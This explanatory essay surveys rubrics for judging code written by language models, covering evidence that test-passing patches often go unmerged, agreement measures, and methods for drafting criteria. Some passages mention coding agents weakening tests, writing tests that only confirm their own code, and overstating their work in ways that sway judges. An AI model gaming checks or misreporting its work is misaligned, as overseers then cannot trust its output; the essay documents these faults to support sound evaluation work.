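# Rubrics for judging code written by language models: drafting criteria automatically and reconciling them with human annotation

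## What a rubric for code is, and why tests are not enough

A rubric is a written list of criteria for judging a piece of work. Teachers mark essays and programs with rubrics, and researchers now use them to grade code from language models. Most benchmarks of such code still rely on tests, which run a program and compare its output with the right answer. Tests are quick and inexpensive to run. But a software team also has to read, maintain and extend the code it accepts, and developers reject a good deal of code that passes every test. A rubric lists what those developers look for, so that another person or a language model can check for it.

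### How people use coding assistants and how benchmarks score them

A coding assistant is a language-model tool that completes, edits, explains or writes code for a developer. Its simplest use is in-editor completion, where the tool proposes the next few lines while the developer types. In chat, the developer describes a problem and gets an explanation with code in it. For an instructed edit, the developer highlights part of a file and writes an instruction such as "handle the timeout here", and the model rewrites that part. A coding agent runs tools and changes a repository (a project's code and its history) by itself. It often submits its work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reviews it and either merges it into the project or sends it back.

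An answer that is good in one of these settings may be poor in another. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) studied developers' choices between pairs of answers in completion, chat and instructed editing. The median chat answer was about fifty times as long as the median completion. The completions came from *Copilot Arena*, an editor extension that shows developers two suggestions and records which one they pick. The edits came from *EDIT-Bench*, a benchmark of 545 problems from real use.

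Most benchmarks judge code by unit tests rather than developers' opinions. A unit test is a short program that calls the code with a fixed input and compares the result with the expected one. The standard score is pass@k, which *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) describes as the probability that at least one of k generated samples passes the tests. When k = 1, this is the share of tasks that a model solves on its first attempt.

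SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of this type for coding agents. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the benchmark's builders drew its 500 tasks from merged pull requests in twelve popular Python repositories and the bug reports behind them, keeping only pull requests that also changed the project's tests. An agent receives the bug report and the code as it stood before the repair. A program then runs the project's tests on the agent's patch (its set of changes), which either passes or fails.

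### A patch that passes and still goes back

Suppose an online shop has a function that computes the average price in an order. A bug report says that the order page crashes when the order is empty, because the function divides by zero. A coding assistant proposes this repair:

```python
def average_price(items):
    try:
        return sum(i.price for i in items) / len(items)
    except Exception:
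        return 0
```

The project has two tests for the function. An empty order must give 0, and an order with items at 10 and 20 must give 15. The patch passes both.

A careful reviewer would still send it back. The line `except Exception` catches nearly every error, not just division by zero. If some other fault left an item without a price, the old code would stop with an error message, but the new code returns 0 and the shop displays a wrong average without anyone noticing. The assistant also did not use `mean_or_zero`, a helper function in the repository that most of the neighbouring code uses for this situation.

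Adding a test in which a price is missing would expose the swallowed error. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, a study at Google, accept that better tests help, but argue that writing tests for every requirement is impractical in large systems. The unused helper is a harder case, because code that calls `mean_or_zero` and code that repeats its logic can behave identically, and then no test of behaviour can tell them apart.

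Real patches fail in this way too. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in a C++ project where the model had to send all warnings through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning, then wrote the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The user sees the same text either way. The patch still failed a must-have criterion, one that a submission must meet to pass, because it works only while `LOG_WARNING()` and the error stream send their output to the same place, and a later change to the function could alter that.

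### How often it happens

Incorrect patches were passing tests before coding agents existed. Shi and colleagues cite the results of three earlier program-repair tools on Defects4J, a standard collection of Java bugs. Only between 51.5% and 62.5% of the patches that passed the tests were correct.

For agents, the most direct evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real issues from two open-source repositories. The agent passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 points). METR staff then reviewed 15 of its pull requests by hand and judged that none could be merged without changes. Of the four that had passed the tests, all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had faulty documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and one got the core function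 wrong. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a patch that had passed the tests, on tasks that had taken the original developers 1.3 hours.

Four patches is a small sample, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects. METR (2026) addressed both weaknesses. It recruited four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, to review 296 pull requests from five models. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier, without being told which patches people had written. They accepted 68% of the human patches, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would therefore score 50%. Even after this correction, the test-based scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' scores. The maintainers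 would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

The 68% means that maintainers turned down about a third of the repairs that their own projects had once accepted, so a single yes or no from one expert is evidently a noisy standard. METR also asked how far each patch had come towards being mergeable, and about 85% of the human patches got a rating of 80% or more. With that rating as the bar, the models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

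METR asked maintainers to choose a main reason for each patch they rejected. Besides poor code quality, the reasons included breaking other code and failing to solve the problem, so the tests had missed wrong behaviour as well as bad workmanship. METR draws a limited conclusion because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, unlike human contributors, and better instructions might remove many of the faults. On the other hand, the maintainers had instructions to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

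The newest model in that study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the figure of one half may well be out of date. Nobody seems to have repeated METR's comparison on current models, but more recent evidence suggests that a gap remains. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), open-source maintainers wrote grading criteria for tasks from their own repositories, and the best model in October, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. Cognition sells a coding agent, and its must-have criteria also cover correctness, so some of the lost points reflect code that does not work. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) shows the gap more clearly. Models that restructured existing code passed the tests about 15 to 40 percentage points more often than they met all the must-have criteria.

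Other evidence also suggests that tests are not enough. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents repeatedly extend their own programs and measured the share of redundant or duplicated lines. By this measure, the agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python repositories, and it grew more verbose in about three quarters of the runs. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026), a maintainer of the database engine Apache DataFusion, writes that he still sees plenty of "correct" AI code that solves the wrong problem, or one that nobody has.

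Some projects are less strict. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) reports that developers merged 73.5% of the agent pull requests in its sample, including many that introduced new warnings from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code for likely errors and poor style. A merge also doesn't prove that the code works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged patches that agents wrote to make software faster, and found that nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. A maintainer's approval is therefore better evidence of acceptability than of correctness, and a benchmark needs to check both.

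Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI points out that the tests in a pull request can be too strict, because developers wrote them to confirm one particular change rather than to accept every valid solution. A correct patch may then fail because its error message is different. In METR's small check of patches that had failed the tests, this had happened on only one issue out of 27, but humans had already screened SWE-bench Verified for such tests.

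### The parts of a rubric

Rubrics for code come from programming courses. Several teaching assistants may mark hundreds of solutions to one exercise, and a student's mark should not depend on which of them marked it. A course rubric typically assigns points for correctness, style, documentation and testing.

A rubric for the shop's patch could have four criteria. A criterion is one written requirement or quality that a rater judges separately from the others, and the decision on one criterion for one piece of code is a verdict. In this invented case, two engineers and a language model have each given their verdicts:

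| Criterion | First engineer | Second engineer | Human reference label | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An empty order gives 0 | met | met | met | met |
| Errors other than an empty order still reach the caller | not met | not met | not met | not met |
| The function handles an empty order as the neighbouring code does | met | not met | not met | met |
| The patch changes no other function | met | met | met | met |

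The engineers disagree about the neighbouring code. The first found an old function nearby with a similar `try` block, while the second noticed that all the other functions there call `mean_or_zero`. They discuss it and agree on "not met". That decision is the human reference label, the standard for checking any automatic grader.

The automatic grader here is an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether code meets a criterion or, in other designs, which of two answers is better. This judge got the criterion about neighbouring code wrong, perhaps because its prompt contained the patch but not the surrounding files. If "errors reach the caller" is a must-have criterion, the patch fails overall, however many other criteria it meets.

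All four criteria belong to a task-specific rubric, written for this bug alone. A shared rubric applies the same criteria to every task in a dataset, so it needs more general wording, such as "the code follows the conventions of the repository".

### From a draft to a score

Writing good criteria for hundreds of tasks takes a lot of expert time, so researchers use language models to draft them. A model receives the bug report, often with a reference solution (a known correct answer, such as the patch that developers merged), and proposes criteria. Engineers then correct this draft rubric. For example, they might remove a requirement that the code call `mean_or_zero` on a particular line, because a valid fix could be written differently. If engineers have also written their own criteria, someone has to merge the two sets, remove duplicates and record each criterion's provenance (whether it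 came from a model, from people or from both).

People then use the merged rubric to label a sample of code. Researchers calibrate the LLM judge against those labels, changing its instructions or the wording of the criteria where it goes wrong, and then combine its verdicts into a score. Finally, they validate the score by testing whether it measures the quality it is supposed to measure. For the shop's rubric, they could check whether the shop's developers would rather merge the patches with higher scores.

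Labelling and calibration both need a measure of agreement. The plain percentage flatters the raters, because two people who say "yes" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts that luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of verdicts on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which we would expect them to agree if each kept their own rate of "yes" and "no" but assigned the answers at random.

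In an example with 100 verdicts, both raters say "yes" on 70 and "no" on 15, the first alone says "yes" on 10, and the second alone on 5. They agree on 85 verdicts, so p_o = 0.85. The first rater says "yes" 80 times and the second 75 times. By chance, both would say "yes" with probability 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60 and "no" with probability 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, so p_e = 0.65. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.20 / 0.35, or about 0.57, which means the raters achieved a little over half of the agreement possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, although the figure can mislead when nearly all the verdicts are the same.

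Shi and colleagues used kappa to see whether a shared rubric makes human reviewers more consistent. Three of the researchers judged 52 test-passing patches for five bugs. Kappa between pairs of raters was 0.19 to 0.39 when each rater used their own rubric, and 0.53 to 0.84 when both used the same one.

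## Choosing the kind of criteria

A team building a benchmark has to choose the kind of rubric before drafting criteria. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which presents an open-source library for rubric-based judging, sorts the options into five groups. Evaluation mode covers whether the judge scores one answer or compares two, and whether it gets a reference solution. Rubric structure covers whether there is one overall score or a set of criteria, and what form each verdict takes. The other three groups are judging strategy (one judge or several), calibration (whether the judge gets worked examples) and reasoning (how much reasoning the judge produces before answering). A team can change those three after finishing the rubric, but changing the mode or structure usually means rewriting the criteria.

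Judging code also requires deciding whether the criteria apply to one task or to the whole dataset, and what evidence the judge gets besides the code. This scheme has no separate group for either question.

### Task-specific or shared criteria

A task-specific criterion can name the function, the error and the expected behaviour, but every task needs a new set. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent explores the repository and writes 13 to 26 criteria for each bug. A team can write a shared rubric once and use it for every task. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 11 qualities, including whether the code runs and how well the interface works, to score 129 tasks from real users' sessions.

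*Rubric Is All You Need* (Pathak, Nakka and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of criteria on 230 Java solutions by students. Eighty came from one university exam, in which students filled in seven methods of a partly written program. The other 150 answered 25 algorithm problems from a practice website, six per problem: three correct, one wrong, one too slow and one that did not compile. Two final-year students agreed on a mark for each solution, using a question-specific rubric that gives each step full marks or none.

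For the algorithm problems, the rubric lists several approaches, each with its own steps. To check whether two words are anagrams, for example, a student can count letters in one array, count them in two, or sort both words and compare them. A language model first identified the student's approach. An ensemble of models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then marked each step by vote. In the question-agnostic condition, the ensemble instead graded the code on a general scale from 0 to 4.

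The table compares the automatic marks with the human ones. It also includes a judge with five general headings (such as format and time complexity) and a judge with no rubric. Pathak and colleagues sorted the marks into five bands to calculate kappa.

| Judge's instructions | Algorithms: correlation | Algorithms: kappa | Exam: correlation | Exam: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-specific rubric | 0.825 | 0.646 | 0.900 | 0.545 |
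| Question-agnostic rubric | 0.562 | 0.156 | 0.904 | 0.512 |
| Five general headings | 0.470 | 0.072 | 0.844 | 0.346 |
| No rubric | 0.423 | 0.406 | 0.717 | 0.433 |

The question-specific rubric did far better than the alternatives on the algorithm problems but made almost no difference on the exam. Pathak and colleagues think this is because the prompt also contained a model solution, and the exam answers stayed close to it while the algorithm answers varied a lot. Measured by kappa, the judge did better on the algorithm problems with no rubric than with either general rubric.

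The comparison favours the question-specific rubric because the human markers had used it too, so a judge given that rubric also had the markers' definition of a good answer. But the judge had the same advantage on the exam, where it hardly helped, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

These scores come from classroom exercises and are weak evidence about coding assistants. Each answer was a single Java file, the problems were well known, and the judges are now old models. The pattern seems more likely to carry over. Task-specific criteria should help most where good solutions differ from one another, and a reference solution may provide much of the same benefit where they don't. Listing every acceptable approach is harder for a bug in a large repository than for an anagram exercise, so the criteria for the bug have to describe the result that any good approach would reach.

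*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) examines more directly how specific criteria need to be. The paper is mainly about drafting new rubrics with the help of rubrics for similar questions, but it first tests existing criteria, using material from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, for which physicians wrote the criteria. Several LLM judges had to tell good answers from bad ones with no rubric, with five general qualities such as accuracy and completeness, with 37 more detailed criteria that many questions share, or with criteria for the individual question. The judges were most accurate with the question-specific criteria. With coarser criteria, they often rated the good and the bad answer as equally satisfactory.

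That test contained no code, and Dhole and Agichtein used the paper's other dataset, which covers research questions, only to test drafting. A language model wrote the test's bad answers to satisfy criteria taken from other, randomly chosen medical questions, so an answer could be competent in general and still not address the question. Question-specific criteria would easily expose such an answer. The equivalent for code would be to compare the right patch with a decent patch for a different bug, but a benchmark normally has to separate several attempts at fixing the same bug. The result supports specific criteria, but their advantage on real patches could well be smaller.

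Specific criteria can also be wrong in ways that general ones can't. In *Agentic Rubrics*, Raghavendra and colleagues examined patches that passed the tests but scored poorly on the rubric. GPT-5 classed 54% of the failed criteria as useful, for instance because they pointed to a missed root cause. It classed the other 46% as being of little use, for instance because they were redundant or demanded one particular fix. Because a model did the sorting, the split is only a rough guide. Patches that developers had merged scored well overall, but some lost points because a criterion prescribed where the edit should go. Shi and colleagues met the same problem at Google, where engineers correcting model-written rubrics deleted text from 39 of them, partly so that other valid fixes could pass, and added text to only 3.

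The choice depends on what the benchmark is for. A shared rubric is the right choice for comparing what judges and developers value across many tasks. Suppose a team wants to know whether LLM judges care more about code comments than developers do, a question close to the one Mittal and colleagues study. The team must apply the same criterion about comments to hundreds of tasks. A task-specific criterion applies only to the few patches for its own task, far too few to estimate how much anyone values it or how often the judge applies it correctly.

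A task-specific rubric is better for deciding whether a particular patch is acceptable. A general criterion such as "The code follows the conventions of the repository" leaves the judge to discover which convention matters. The online shop's engineers already know that the patch should use `mean_or_zero` and should not hide a missing price, and they can write both requirements into the rubric.

Some rubrics combine shared criteria with task-specific ones. *PrismaCoder* (Sun, Gong and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to write code for charts and web pages, uses some criteria for every task of one type and adds others for the individual instruction. In *Agentic Rubrics*, every criterion is task-specific but sits under one of four fixed headings: the scope of the edit, the requirements in the bug report, the integrity of the codebase (for example, not weakening tests) and behaviour at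 runtime. The headings let readers compare results across tasks. For example, patches that failed the tests did worse on scope, requirements and runtime behaviour but often still scored well on integrity. Adding these headings takes almost no effort and seems worth doing in any task-specific rubric.

### Yes/no, graded or comparative verdicts

A judge can also give the code one overall score without using criteria, but that score can hide flaws. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a model had to reproduce a web page, and its version drew the footer over a list of services, covering part of a button. The judge that gave an overall score mentioned the footer in its explanation but still awarded 78 out of 100. With separate criteria for the page's appearance, the score was 0.18 out of 1.

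Sun and colleagues then tested whether scoring separate criteria makes LLM judges agree more closely with people. They took 100 samples from their training data, half Python and half web pages. Each of 20 annotators gave ten samples a direct overall score and scored ten others with a rubric, so every sample had two human ratings under each method. Three LLM judges (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5) scored all the samples both ways. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but also handles graded scores and any number of raters.

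| Judge | Alpha, direct scoring | Alpha, with the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.386 | 0.889 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.303 | 0.861 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.514 | 0.918 |

The rise in alpha from 0.30–0.51 to 0.86–0.92 is very large, but in the second condition both the judges and the people scored with the rubric. Two raters who follow the same detailed instructions will agree more even if neither has become a better judge of quality. The Google reviewers in the previous section agreed more once they shared a rubric, with no LLM judge involved. Shared instructions must explain part of the rise, but the study can't show how much. It would help to compare the judges' rubric scores with direct scores from people who hadn't seen the criteria.

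Raters also agreed more on the order of the samples. Kendall's tau-b, which measures this agreement, rose from 0.28–0.44 to 0.64–0.67, so they had not merely learned to use the same part of the scale. But the samples had all passed the project's own rubric-based filter, so few can have been really bad, and people may judge a chart by its looks more readily than a patch. For ordinary code, the study is good evidence that a rubric makes scoring more consistent, but weaker evidence that the scores match what people would have preferred without one.

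Each criterion needs a form of verdict. Yes/no is the simplest and suits most requirements on a patch, since a missing price either causes an error or doesn't. A graded verdict can record partial success. The *Trace2Eval* rubric gives 0, 1 or 2 on each quality, with a written description of what earns each score. Every extra level adds a boundary that raters can draw in different places. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend short scales, such as 1 to 5 instead of 1 to 100, and a clear description of the scale. Their library excludes continuous scores because LLM judges produce them inconsistently from run to run. It allows unordered categories, such as the type of the main error, which are useful for diagnosis. If "partly met" would mean that one of two conditions holds, two yes/no criteria will record more than a single graded one would.

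In a comparative verdict, the judge decides which of two answers is better. People and LLM judges tend to agree more on such comparisons when the quality is subjective, such as helpfulness. Comparative verdicts also fit data in which a developer chose between two suggestions in an editor. But the better of two patches may still be unacceptable. Comparing every pair of 20 patches for one bug also takes 190 assessments, whereas judging each patch separately takes 20. The total rises to 380 if the judge sees each pair in both orders, the usual precaution against position bias (a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt).

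Criteria can describe faults as well as merits. Rao and Callison-Burch argue that LLM judges interpret answers generously and so find merits in answers of very different quality, and that fault criteria counteract this. But it is easy to give a criterion the wrong sign. Dhole and Agichtein show a medical rubric, written by a language model, in which a criterion beginning "Avoids suggesting any home management" carries minus five points. The judge adds up the points of every criterion an answer satisfies, so an answer that safely avoids such suggestions loses five points. A criterion with a penalty should describe the fault itself, such as "the patch hides errors caused by a missing price".

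### What the judge gets to see

The web page with the misplaced footer passed all five criteria when the judge checked its code, because the text, colours and footer style were all there. The rendered page met only one of five. A judge that reads only code has to predict what the program will do, which is unreliable for anything visual or interactive. In *Trace2Eval*, seven of the 11 qualities can be judged from the source code alone. The other four (whether the code runs, whether its data is authentic, how the interface behaves and how it presents information) require a running program or a screenshot.

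Running code requires a working environment for every task, which takes a lot of work to build, so Raghavendra and colleagues designed *Agentic Rubrics* to work without execution. Their criteria on runtime behaviour are predictions made from reading the patch. If a team already has an environment, a test is a better way to check, for example, that an empty order gives 0, and the team can focus the rubric on what tests miss.

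When judging a coding agent, the judge could also read the full record of the agent's actions, including the files it opened, the commands it ran and what it wrote along the way. Some faults are visible only in this record. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) has a judge check each attempt for 28 behaviours. One is failing to inspect the relevant code or documentation. Another is taking a test's expected values from the code instead of the task, so that the test only confirms what the code already does. The judge marks a behaviour as present only if it finds specific evidence in the record. When the behaviours are faults, this rule favours the agent, because any fault the judge overlooks counts as absent.

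The record of how the agent worked can also mislead the judge. Raghavendra and colleagues withhold it, so their judge sees only the bug report, the rubric and the final patch. They cite earlier work in which an agent's account of its own thinking swayed the verdict. A judge that reads "all edge cases now handled" may believe it instead of checking. Since a maintainer has to live with the patch and not the process that produced it, it is probably safest to judge the patch without the record, and to judge criteria about how the agent worked in a separate call that includes it.

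### Making a criterion judgeable

Suppose a draft rubric for the shop's patch contains this criterion:

> The error handling is robust and follows the project's conventions.

Most engineers would agree with the criterion "Error handling is robust and follows the project's conventions", but they could easily reach different verdicts when applying it. It contains two conditions, so a rater has no clear answer for a patch that handles errors well but ignores the project's helper function. "Robust" has no fixed meaning, and nobody can check the conventions from the patch alone because they are in other files.

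Two criteria would replace it:

- If an item has no price, the resulting error reaches the caller of `average_price`.
- The repository's `mean_or_zero(values)` returns the mean of a list, or 0 for an empty list. The patch obtains its average from this helper, directly or through another function.

Each criterion now has one condition that a rater can check by reading the patch. The second criterion explains what the helper does, so the judge doesn't have to find it in the repository. The words "directly or through another function" let the developer organise the repair differently.

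A criterion must also make sense on its own, because many judges receive only one at a time. One step in the exam rubric of Pathak and colleagues reads "Create a new player using this information", where "this information" refers to the step before. A judge that received the whole rubric gave marks averaging 8 percentage points above the human marks, with a correlation of 0.912. A judge that received one step per call gave marks averaging 33 points below the human marks, with a correlation of 0.742. Pathak and colleagues explain that a judge given only one step awards no mark unless the code meets that step fully. Steps that depend on one another may have added to the problem.

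They conclude that a judge should get the entire rubric at once. Rao and Callison-Burch instead recommend a separate call for each criterion, so that a good impression on one does not influence the judgment of the next. The exam result does not rule out separate calls, since the human marking was lenient and the steps were not written to stand alone. Self-contained criteria can be judged together or separately, so a team can test both methods against its human labels.

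A judge sometimes can't decide whether code meets even a well-written criterion, for example when a patch refers to a file that the judge doesn't have. Rao and Callison-Burch let the judge answer "cannot assess" in such cases instead of guessing. If the judge repeatedly gives that answer for the same criterion, either the judge needs more evidence or the criterion needs rewriting.

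## Drafting criteria with a language model

The simplest way to draft a rubric is to give a language model the task and ask for criteria. These criteria are usually sensible but vague, because the model has little information beyond the wording of the task. Most drafting methods therefore also show the model pairs of answers, a reference solution, examples of good and bad work, or rubrics for similar tasks. Others train the model to write better rubrics. The choice depends mainly on what material a team already has. Records of developers' choices cover many tasks, so they lead to criteria that apply across tasks, while a reference solution leads to criteria for one task.

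### Pairs of answers

A team may know which of two answers developers preferred without knowing why. Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, use a language model to find the qualities on which paired answers differ:

1. The model reads a batch of pairs and lists the ways in which the answers differ.
2. It merges proposals that describe the same quality.
3. LLM judges decide, for each pair, which answer shows more of each quality.
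4. The method keeps the qualities that judges apply consistently and that help to predict people's preferences or which model wrote an answer.

For two patches to the online shop's function, the output might be "catches only the expected error, or catches every error". This describes a difference between the patches, but the developers' choices are needed to determine which behavior is better. Mittal and colleagues use *VibeCheck* in their comparison of developers with LLM judges.

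*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) starts from the recorded preferences:

1. The model sees a pair of answers and the one people preferred, and suggests principles that would explain the choice.
2. The method groups similar principles and keeps one from each group.
3. A model applies each remaining principle to the recorded pairs.
4. The principles that most often pick the preferred answer go into the final list.

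A principle for the shop could be "Choose the patch that lets unexpected errors reach the caller". Both methods can produce principles based on a trait that the preferred patches happen to share, rather than on the reason they were preferred. For example, if the shorter patches in a dataset happened to contain fewer bugs, the list of principles might include "Choose the shorter patch".

Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026), in *CriterAlign*, apply the idea to code. They use BigCodeReward, a benchmark in which people chose between two programs for the same instruction, often with a screenshot or the program's output to look at. Their method has four steps:

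1. For a fifth of the examples, an LLM judge picks the better program and explains why.
2. A second model sees how people voted and suggests their reasons.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads all these records and writes guidance on what people care about and the judge tends to miss or misjudge. Some of it is general, and some applies to one category, such as web design or games.
4. The guidance goes into the prompts of the model that drafts criteria, the judge that applies them and the judge that makes the final choice. No model is retrained.

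On the remaining examples, a judge with no criteria agreed with people 60.4% of the time, compared with 66.3% for the full method. Better drafting accounted for only a small part of this improvement. Agreement was 62.2% without the guidance, 63.4% when only the drafting model received it, and 64.6% when only the judge applying the criteria received it.

Model-written criteria can also make judging worse. Li and colleagues tested several earlier methods that draft criteria and then judge each program separately. These methods scored between 48.1% and 55.0%, lower than the judge scored with no criteria. The best of them rose to 61.8% when the judge compared the two programs directly on each criterion, so a large part of the problem was how the judge used the criteria.

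In the paper's example, the instruction asks for a C++ program that prints Rule 30, a pattern in which each cell in a row turns on or off depending on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The drafted criteria include whether the program uses colour effectively, whether its output is "visually appealing and easy to interpret", and whether it applies the rule consistently near the edges. The judge chose the second program based on these criteria.

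The first program's more basic fault is that it implements the wrong rule. Under Rule 30 a single live cell spreads into a triangle, but in this program it only moves one place to the right each generation. None of the five criteria that Li and colleagues show tests whether the rule is correct, and the judge's choice, though sensible, was based on secondary reasons.

### The task and a reference solution

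A reference solution can reveal requirements that the bug report leaves out. Drafting from one typically goes like this:

1. The model gets the bug report, the relevant code and the reference solution.
2. It lists what any acceptable solution must do and rates the importance of each requirement.
3. A judge applies the draft to the reference solution. If the reference fails a criterion, the criterion is probably wrong.
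4. People correct the draft.

*Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), which tests how well models write research papers, uses much the same process but skips step 3. GPT-5.4 drafts criteria from the original paper, and the researchers correct them where necessary.

The main danger is that the model describes the reference instead of the requirement. Suppose the shop's developers merged this patch:

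```python
def average_price(items):
    prices = [item.price for item in items]
    return mean_or_zero(prices)
```

A model might draft the following two criteria from it:

> The function gets its average from `mean_or_zero`, directly or through another function.
>
> The function stores the prices in a variable before it computes the average.

The first criterion reflects a real convention of the project, but the second reflects only how one developer happened to write the code. An equally good patch that passes the list straight to `mean_or_zero` would fail the second.

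Raghavendra and colleagues avoid this by hiding the reference from their drafting agent, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent can search the repository and read its existing tests but can't see the merged patch, the hidden tests or the project's history. It weights each criterion from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (must have).

They tested the rubrics by using them to choose one of 16 patches for each bug in SWE-bench Verified. The table shows how often the chosen patch passed the hidden tests, for patches from two models.

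| How the patch is chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| By tests that the agent wrote | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| By similarity to a patch that the agent wrote | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| By an LLM judge without a rubric | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| By the agent's rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| By the hidden tests (the best possible choice) | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The same agent, with the same access to the repository, wrote the tests, the patch and the rubric. The rubric was the most useful of the three. Raghavendra and colleagues suggest that scoring fixes by their similarity to the agent's patch worked less well because it penalizes correct fixes that look different.

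The experiment shows that such drafts can help find working patches. It gives less evidence about whether the drafts catch faults that tests miss, because it used tests to determine which choices were right.

### Good and bad examples

Another approach is to draft too many criteria and keep those that separate good work from bad. Biyani, Bajpai and colleagues (2024) did this at Microsoft with RUBICON, a method for judging conversations between developers and a debugging assistant:

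1. People label a set of conversations as good or bad.
2. A model reads them and writes many candidate criteria.
3. An LLM judge scores the conversations with the candidates.
4. The method keeps the set of criteria whose scores best separate the good conversations from the bad ones.

A surviving criterion might be "The assistant explains what caused the error before it proposes a fix". "The assistant is polite" would probably drop out, because it is true of both good and bad conversations.

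RUBICON is now mainly of historical interest, but its selection step lives on. A newer method with a confusingly similar name, by Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, does without human labels. It assumes that answers from a stronger model are usually better than answers from a weaker one:

1. Collect five answers to the task from a stronger model and three from a weaker one.
2. Draft five rubrics and keep the one whose criteria best separate the two groups.
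3. Add missing criteria, taking some from the other four drafts and some from a check of the task's explicit requirements.
4. Have a model write a deliberately bad answer, and another answer that meets every criterion so far. A reviewer that hasn't seen the rubric looks for faults in both, and a model turns any fault the rubric missed into a new criterion.
5. Remove criteria that favour the weaker model or that an evasive answer could meet. Then repeat from step 3 if necessary.

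The measure of separation is simple:

edge = pass rate of the stronger model's answers − pass rate of the weaker model's answers

The judge gives three verdicts on each answer. If a criterion is judged "met" in 12 of 15 verdicts on the stronger model's answers and 3 of 9 on the weaker model's, its edge is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. The method removes any criterion with an edge below −0.10.

Tkachenko and colleagues report that scores from these rubrics agree with scores from expert rubrics 9% better than those from the best competing method. None of their benchmarks is devoted to code, and the assumption about stronger models could fail there. A stronger coding agent may well fix more bugs but also make more unnecessary edits. A criterion against unnecessary edits would then score the stronger agent lower, so the method would delete it even if maintainers care about it.

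### Rubrics for similar tasks

If a team already has some good rubrics, it can use them as examples. The method of Dhole and Agichtein, called RubricRAG, searches for the most relevant ones:

1. An embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers, compares the new question with all the earlier ones.
2. The method retrieves the most similar questions and their human-written rubrics, 20 of them in the medical test.
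3. A language model reads these examples and drafts a rubric for the new question.

One question in the medical test came from a person in labour at a small rural health post without a surgery unit. With no examples, the model wrote general criteria about urgent transfer and warning signs. With retrieved examples, it also wrote the criterion "Includes practical advice on preparing for transport, such as securing the mother's position".

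Dhole and Agichtein found that the share of the physicians' criteria with no close match in the draft fell from 56% without examples to 41% with retrieval, and the share of drafted criteria that matched nothing the physicians wrote fell from 56% to 42%. But the drafts also became more repetitive. One criterion might reward an answer for recommending a transfer while another took points off for failing to recommend it, so a single fault counted twice.

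A newer method, RubricDuo, organises old rubrics into a network of shared concepts and the specific criteria that came from them. *From Cases to Criteria* (2026) reports that RubricDuo matches expert rubrics better than earlier automatic methods do.

Neither method has a published test on repository bugs, but retrieval seems well suited to them. Bugs in the same repository often involve the same conventions, so an earlier rubric that mentions `mean_or_zero` could alert the model to that helper. The rubric could also lead the model to require the helper where it doesn't belong.

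### Training a model to write rubrics

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GenRubric*, train a model to write rubrics without giving it human verdicts on the rubrics. They first train it on about 207,000 existing or synthetic examples, some of them about code. The model then improves through trial and error:

1. It writes eight rubrics for the same question.
2. A second model writes one answer to fit each rubric.
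3. A judge scores every answer with every rubric.
4. A rubric earns a high reward if the answer written for it also scores well on the other rubrics.
5. Smaller rewards go to rubrics and criteria that separate the answers, and criteria that duplicate others lose some reward.

The main reward for rubric *i* is:

r_i = (1/m) × Σ_j (s_ij / P_j)

Here m is the number of usable rubrics, s_ij is the number of points that the answer written for rubric *i* receives under rubric *j*, and P_j is the maximum possible under rubric *j*.

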